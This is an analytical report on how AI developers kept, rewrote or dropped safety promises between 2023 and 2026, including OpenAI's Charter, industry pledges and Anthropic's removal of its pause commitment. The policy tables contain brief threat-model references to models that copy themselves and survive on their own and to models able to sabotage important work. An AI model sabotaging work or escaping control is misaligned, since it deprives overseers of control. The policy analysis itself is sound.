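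Critics thought the arrangement was weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar doubts among experts and advocates. The nonprofit's board did overrule the business in November 2023, which partly rebuts Weissman's claim. But the attempt failed, and nothing in the terms would stop employees from forcing another board to back down.

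OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control but failed to. It did get ordinary shares with uncapped returns, as its investors had demanded.

### What became of the Charter

Delaware's terms also require the company to use the Charter's principles in pursuing the mission. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, with the clause about assisting a rival intact, but by then OpenAI had published a newer set of principles.

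In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them involves assisting a rival. The closest passage is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it describes waiting together, which is a smaller sacrifice than helping a competitor win.

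Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman did not say this in his post, which does not mention the Charter. He promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but gave no reason for leaving out the clause about stepping aside. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones.

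Many companies similarly dropped emissions targets by leaving them out of later reports, but OpenAI has told two attorneys general that it will use the Charter's principles. If OpenAI deleted the clause, Bonta's office could argue that OpenAI had breached the agreement, although OpenAI could reply that it only had to publish whatever the Charter said at the time. Ignoring the clause is safer for OpenAI than deleting it, since nobody can show that a rival has met the trigger.

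The company has also changed the wording of its mission. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared when OpenAI restructured. The California agreement protects the version of the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the company cannot change its own copy without the nonprofit's written approval.

### Musk v. OpenAI

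Musk had a stronger legal position than the petitioners because he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. His lawyer Steven Molo compared the change to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

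Musk sought $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If granted, these remedies could have affected OpenAI far more than the attorneys general's actions did.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not consider whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

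Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date was a question of fact, and said in court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, Fortune (2026) reported.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI argued that any harm Musk complained of had happened before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Yet in 2019 the nonprofit still controlled everything, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. By the time the case looked stronger, the deadline had passed, in the jury's view. Jennings and Bonta avoided this problem because they reviewed a transaction before it happened.

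The trial did some damage to Altman, since several witnesses called him dishonest. But OpenAI remained on course for one of the largest stock market listings in history until September, when it ruled out a 2026 listing, citing AI safety (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*).

### Officials and public opinion

OpenAI's record broadly supports the view that officials with power over charitable assets constrained it more than public opinion did. OpenAI had made a specific computing pledge, and its failure to keep it was embarrassing and well reported, but it could ignore the criticism because nobody outside the company had any say over its computing budget. It could not ignore Jennings and Bonta as easily, because a legal challenge from either might have delayed a restructuring that investors had made a condition of their funding.

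Jennings opened her review six months before the coalition petitioned Bonta, so the petition cannot explain why she acted. But she was responding to news reports, and both attorneys general are elected, so public opinion may have mattered because it reached officials who could act on it. Former employees and campaigners gave the officials arguments and some political cover, and it is hard to know how firmly the officials would have pressed OpenAI without this help.

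It is harder to tell whether customers would leave if OpenAI broke a promise. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in early 2026 after OpenAI signed a deal with the American military, according to Desmarais, but they were objecting to the deal itself, not to a broken promise. The Charter's clause is probably too obscure to provoke a boycott.

The officials may also have won mainly because OpenAI could easily accept what they asked for. Keeping the nonprofit in control did not stop the company from reaching its $852 billion valuation, whereas refusing might have lost it the whole deal. The attorneys general did not insist on keeping the cap on returns, and neither set of terms lets an official decide when OpenAI must stop competing with a safer rival.

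## AI companies' safety promises since 2023

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets an official take the company to court, but the safety promises that OpenAI and its rivals made to governments in 2023 and 2024 have no such backing. The largest American developers have since weakened several of these promises, usually the ones that could cost the most to keep, with little visible harm to themselves.

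### Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share safety information, and guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish safety reports, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

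In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep their commitments only until regulation covered the same issues. The document sets no penalty for breaking them. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke its public commitments.

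The second set of promises came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed, including xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must publish a safety framework that sets thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also makes a pause commitment with an explicit trigger, promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

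But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, so a company can rewrite its framework without breaking the agreement. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

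### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the first set of promises against what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, worded as closely as possible to the original text. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments were vague. For example, it is hard to say what would count as "protecting children".

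The 16 companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with 83% each, and Apple did worst, with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. No company showed that it was helping citizens understand the technology. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway.

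The scores cover only what companies published, and the companies had promised to publish only safety reports. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on security. Other parts of the method were generous. Many companies that make no audio or images received all four points for labelling them, which adds 13 percentage points to a score. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores therefore don't measure how many promises companies kept, but they show how little an outsider could find out 17 months after the first signing.

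The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited what the first seven were already doing. If so, a high score does not prove that the promise changed anything, just as meeting an emissions target does not.

### The July 2026 review

A later review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), examined how the promises themselves had changed. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Public radio station WBUR covered the review in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study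 finds* (2026).

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, because the reviewers also gave credit for detail, threat analysis and outside review. A company can evidently drop its most demanding promise and stay at the top of the ranking if its rivals do the same.

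Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its fears. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. It also argued that having a few companies decide in private what is safe would itself be a risk.

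Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them had answered it, after little interest at first. This may be a small reputational effect, but filling in a questionnaire takes little effort.

### Google and weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

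In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. They were appealing to changed circumstances, the kind of reason that reduced public disapproval of presidents who backed down in the crisis experiments. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and some employees objected, but Google did not restore the pledge.

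Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7% the next day, but Alphabet had just reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend $75 billion in a year, mostly on computing infrastructure. Those were much more obvious concerns for investors than the principles, and any small penalty over the principles would be impossible to detect in a fall that size.

Google's employees were once an effective audience, since they forced the company to give up a contract in 2018. By 2025 an employee who objected to military work had fewer companies to move to. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses and reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. As with the banks, each company that backed out made it easier for the others to do the same.

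### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In its first safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing any model whose risk stayed "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and added that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

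Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. There is a reasonable case for the clause, since OpenAI may protect nobody by holding back a model if a rival's similar model is already helping people make a biological weapon.

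The clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful company in the market. Suppose outsiders could rate safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI requires 90. A rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could then drop to 41 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not risen much. Other developers with similar clauses could then lower theirs too. The institute's reviewers found this attitude among all the developers they looked at and warned that it encourages a race to the bottom. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers.

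Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained in 2025 that the company had also dropped a requirement to test some modified versions of its models without listing this among the changes. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the institute's December 2025 and July 2026 reviews, though the institute does not say how much the framework contributed. Judging by OpenAI's valuation a year later, the change did not deter investors. Regulators did not punish it either. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, but it cited national security, not a broken promise.

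### Late and missing reports

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter had no legal force, and no government penalised the company.

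In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments partly support that reasoning. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. A developer can therefore avoid the reporting commitment by calling a model an incremental update, and outsiders would need the unpublished test results to dispute that label.

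Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reviewers still gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed safety commitments, although one called the commitments "generic". Raters had similarly rewarded firms for announcing emissions targets for 2020.

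Disclosure is even patchier for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending invoices. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents for only four of 30 leading agents.

### Breaking, rewriting and lapsing

A company breaks a promise when it violates a commitment that is still in force. It can also rewrite the commitment before keeping it would hurt its interests, or let it lapse by neither acting on it nor commenting.

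| Promise | What happened | How the company left it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: publish safety reports | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after release | Broke it, arguably |
| Mistral and Z.ai: publish a framework by February 2025 | None by June 2026 | Let it lapse |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Removed in February 2025 | Rewrote it |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause if a model is too dangerous | Weakened or voided by June 2026 | Rewrote it |

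Rewriting is the most common of these, especially for the promises that matter most. All the weakened pause pledges, including Anthropic's, changed this way. But the table lists only a few well-known cases, and lapses are easy to miss because nobody announces them. Among the 2020 emissions targets, lapses outnumbered open failures. Those targets had a fixed deadline, which gave struggling companies a reason to stop mentioning them. A pause pledge has no date and takes effect only when a dangerous model arrives, so the developer has time to change the wording first.

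Rewriting a safety promise early can cost a developer less than keeping or breaking it later. Suppose a developer sees an even chance that a model will cross its danger threshold within a year. If it does, holding the model back would cost $3 billion, and releasing it in breach of the promise would bring an expected penalty of $2 billion. Leaving the promise in place therefore has an expected cost of at least $1 billion, while rewriting it today would cost $200 million in bad publicity.

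| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise, and pause if necessary | $1.5 billion |
| Leave the promise in place, and break it if necessary | $1 billion |
| Rewrite the promise now | $0.2 billion |

The developer rewrites the promise. Now suppose that angrier customers and officials raise the penalty for a breach to $6 billion. Breaking the promise would then have an expected cost of $3 billion, so a developer that couldn't rewrite the promise would keep it. But rewriting still costs only $200 million, so the developer rewrites it. In this example, a heavier penalty for breaches has no effect unless rewriting costs more than the $1.5 billion it takes to keep the promise.

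None of the four developers is known to have released a model in open breach of a pause pledge, but the reason is unclear. The pledges may have held, no model may have crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, or the companies may have changed the pledges in time.

### The 2026 commitments

At the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. On penalties, the administration described the commitments as "morally binding", according to Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball notes that the United States is sticking to self-regulation.

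These promises are at least easier to check than the earlier ones. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the new year, but what the auditor may publish will matter more. The institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests. They also noted that the outsiders who did test models were less independent because developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay them.

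## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the AI industry's first safety framework in September 2023. It included a pause commitment, which Anthropic removed in February 2026. Anthropic had more to lose than most companies by removing such a commitment. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and it had long presented itself as the most responsible AI developer. Target's customers seem to have punished its retreat partly because they had believed its earlier promises, so one might have expected Anthropic's allies and customers to react strongly too.

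### What would have triggered a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched safeguards to a model's capabilities, with each set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. In the 2023 version, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or to hold back their release, if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

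A pause therefore required both a dangerous model and missing safeguards. Suppose Anthropic found in March that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and needed until June to secure the model against theft. The policy would have required a three-month pause. If Anthropic had finished the security work in February, it could have continued without pausing.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, without announcing a pause. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Only the company knows how much it would have done anyway, but the promise may well have changed its behaviour while the cost of keeping it was modest. The higher levels, where safeguards would cost far more, were still largely undefined.

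The commitment also had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause about rivals six months later.

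### Edits before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of these versions, and the policy's own changelog gives reasons for each change. Some of them made the policy less demanding:

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines made the tests worse |
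| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now prompted more testing, not automatically stricter safeguards | The level of ability first chosen did not justify ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | It added needless complexity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | A few employees stealing a model would not much change the risk |

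Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques. It judged that these lapses posed little risk.

The March 2025 edit mattered most for a pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the original policy by citing a commitment that, by the time the company reached ASL-3, it would set conditions for halting after that level. Anthropic appears to have dropped that commitment two months before it activated ASL-3. Each edit has a plausible reason, and version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. But thezvi complained that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and the timing partly supports that complaint.

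### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version left out the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
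|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that help expert teams make new, deadlier weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security close to RAND's level 4 |
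| Models with the access and ability to sabotage important work | Report on their abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that they will not carry out dangerous sabotage |
| Models that automate or greatly speed up research | Attempt ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test models' behaviour and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that neither users backed by powerful states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

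RAND, an American research organisation, grades how well developers protect their model weights, and level 4 is meant to keep out attackers working for states. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but withdrew its promise to add stronger ones later.

The company added two new requirements in return. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and why it went ahead with them. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls public targets but "not hard commitments". It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goals to be achievable and judges its own progress, so meeting them is weak evidence that it would keep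 a promise that threatened its business.

### The promise that depends on rivals

Appendix A of the new policy still contains a promise to delay, but it depends on what competitors do. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, which at first meant models able to squeeze two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic set out three situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** Anthropic will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
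- **All its close competitors are careful.** Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better precaution.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless, which is close to the situation the company says it is preparing for. Suppose it has five close rivals, and each has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong case for its own safety. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five can do so is about 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all five, and it acknowledged that it will often lack enough information. As with OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival, the company making the promise judges whether the condition has been met.

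Anthropic revised the policy four more times by the summer. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect as of 8 July, keeps the same three situations and says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others, a point Anthropic introduced in April as a clarification. The wording accurately reflects the company's freedom to pause, but nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider it.

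The later versions changed who can check on the company. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to demand outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But in July, citing sensitive information and its growth, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so 200 would be less than 4% of the staff. The others still get a lightly redacted version, but fewer people can now spot a problem hidden by the redactions.

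The policy allows Anthropic to rewrite it again. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version with a list of the differences, but this requirement does not make the policy difficult to change.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The danger depends on all the leading developers, and the others would continue if one paused. In that case, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence the others.

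This argument depends on how much a careful developer can reduce a rival's risk by staying in the race and improving the rival's practices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 5. If the careful developer's influence reduces the rival's share to 3, the total is 4 points, compared with 5 if it pauses and loses that influence. But if its influence reduces the rival's share by only half a point, the total is 5.5, and pausing is safer. Outsiders can't measure this influence, and a developer has commercial reasons to overestimate its own.

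The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Anthropic says it took the cautious option and applied the safeguards. But it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and a company cannot make that case well when it is unsure whether it has crossed one.

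A single company may also be unable to achieve some safeguards. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to be helping by this stage, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it argued that this would have defeated the purpose.

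Williams and Freund give a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to strengthen promises with heavier penalties, because a developer that interprets its own test results may report them less honestly when its promise is stricter. Companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets had a similar reason to keep quiet.

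Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option to a commitment the company would not follow. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway.

Two points weaken Anthropic's argument. The company gave up the promise because of a forecast, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed on, "has not yet arisen". And if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic ought to be pushing hard for regulation. Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning implied, though they recognised that the politics were difficult.

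### The critics' case

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he and thezvi argue that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise and should be held accountable for breaking it.

Anthropic benefited considerably from the commitment. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", in response to his worry that the company was speeding up AI progress. When another critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it drew clear lines, not that the lines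 would never move. By then, according to thezvi, people had decided whether to support Anthropic partly based on such assurances.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics think this makes matters worse. They argue that if the company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it seems to hurt its interests, the promise will hold only when the company would have behaved well anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, said he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the promise.

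The old exception does not fully excuse the change either. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold first or was about to. Under the new policy, as thezvi points out, Anthropic can be the first to cross. Williams and Freund likewise say that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind.

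The pause commitment probably did help to produce the ASL-3 safeguards, so the claim that it was never a promise goes slightly too far. But Anthropic itself says that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost. A pause commitment matters most when keeping it is very expensive, and Anthropic removed this one before that happened, so the critics have the stronger argument on that part of the promise.

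In thezvi's view, Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change to its pause commitment rather than silently breaking the promise later or altering it just before a release. The drawback of this openness was that everyone could see what Anthropic had done.

### Press and customers

According to thezvi, almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". The chance of detection was therefore close to 1, as it was for BP, so a failure to detect the change cannot explain any weakness in the penalty.

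Customers don't seem to have minded much. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 1,200% more than a year earlier. A modest penalty could easily go unnoticed in growth that fast. If the change had reduced revenue by 5% over the whole period, revenue without it would have been about $35 billion, and growth nearly 1,270%. The figures do rule out a large exodus of customers, and most businesses probably buy an AI model for what it can do rather than for the conditions under which its maker would stop development.

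### The flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation ever, raising $81.34 billion at $83 a share, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, and put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion. Nine days later, Nolan reported that its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. Technology shares had been falling since before the flotation, and there is no sign that the old pause commitment contributed to the decline.

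The flotation shows that dropping the commitment did not keep investors away, but it can't show whether they cared. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February, so there is no abnormal return to measure. A 1% loss in the company's value, more than $15 billion at the flotation price, would have gone undetected. Some investors may also have been glad that the commitment had gone, since a long pause would have cost them money. But investors were not simply hostile to caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by roughly 7% when Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks at the end of the month.

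### The AI safety community

The strongest reaction came from people who had been Anthropic's allies. On 18 November, the day before the flotation, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

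The word "quietly" fits the small edits of 2024 and 2025 better than the rewrite, which Anthropic explained at length. But the rewrite was one of the Center's main charges. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February. The Center also objected to the company's lobbying and its pursuit of recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI).

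Guillaume Verdon, one of the signatories, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he presumably did not want Anthropic to pause. His condemnation of the company looks like an inconsistency cost, since he was not defending the policy it had dropped. But the statement also attacks Anthropic for seeking power, and Verdon may have signed mainly for that reason. Other signatories work at or founded rival AI companies.

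On the day of Anthropic's IPO, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, not the return of the pause commitment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, spoke at the protest. These events show that the company had lost the trust of people who had once supported it, though the broken promise was only one of several causes.

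The AI safety community had few ways to punish Anthropic. Its most useful threat was to stop supplying staff, since most of the company's early employees came from that community. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and depends on the community much less than it did in 2021. The more lasting damage may be to its credibility. In the survey experiments, breaking a promise of restraint made many more people doubt the president's future promises, and Williams and Freund expect some people to have less confidence in Anthropic's new commitments. That would hurt the company if it later needed rivals or governments to believe a promise to slow down.

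### The Pentagon dispute

No government agency is known to have penalised Anthropic for removing the commitment. The American government did punish the company in 2026, but for refusing to back down on a separate issue.

In the same weeks as the rewrite, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic held to its position, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's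 speech.

The dispute with the Pentagon makes the consequences of the rewrite harder to measure. Some customers and recruits probably admired the refusal, and their support could have offset losses among people who resented the end of the pause commitment, so revenue figures can't separate the two effects. The critics' words are more useful, because thezvi praised the company for standing up to the Pentagon and still blamed it for breaking its promise. At least for this critic, keeping one commitment did not make up for dropping another.

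The refusal was also narrow, because Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude, not to military work in general. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology in the war on Iran. Still, Anthropic accepted a real penalty for refusing, which is more than it did for the pause commitment.

One explanation, suggested by thezvi, is that a company is more likely to take a particular stand now than to keep a promise to take one later. The Pentagon wanted an answer at once, the two uses were easy to describe, and it would have been obvious if Anthropic had given in. Refusing put government business at risk, but Anthropic could keep developing its models and selling them to everyone else. A long pause would have threatened the whole company, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before any pause was required.

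## The AI slowdowns announced in autumn 2026

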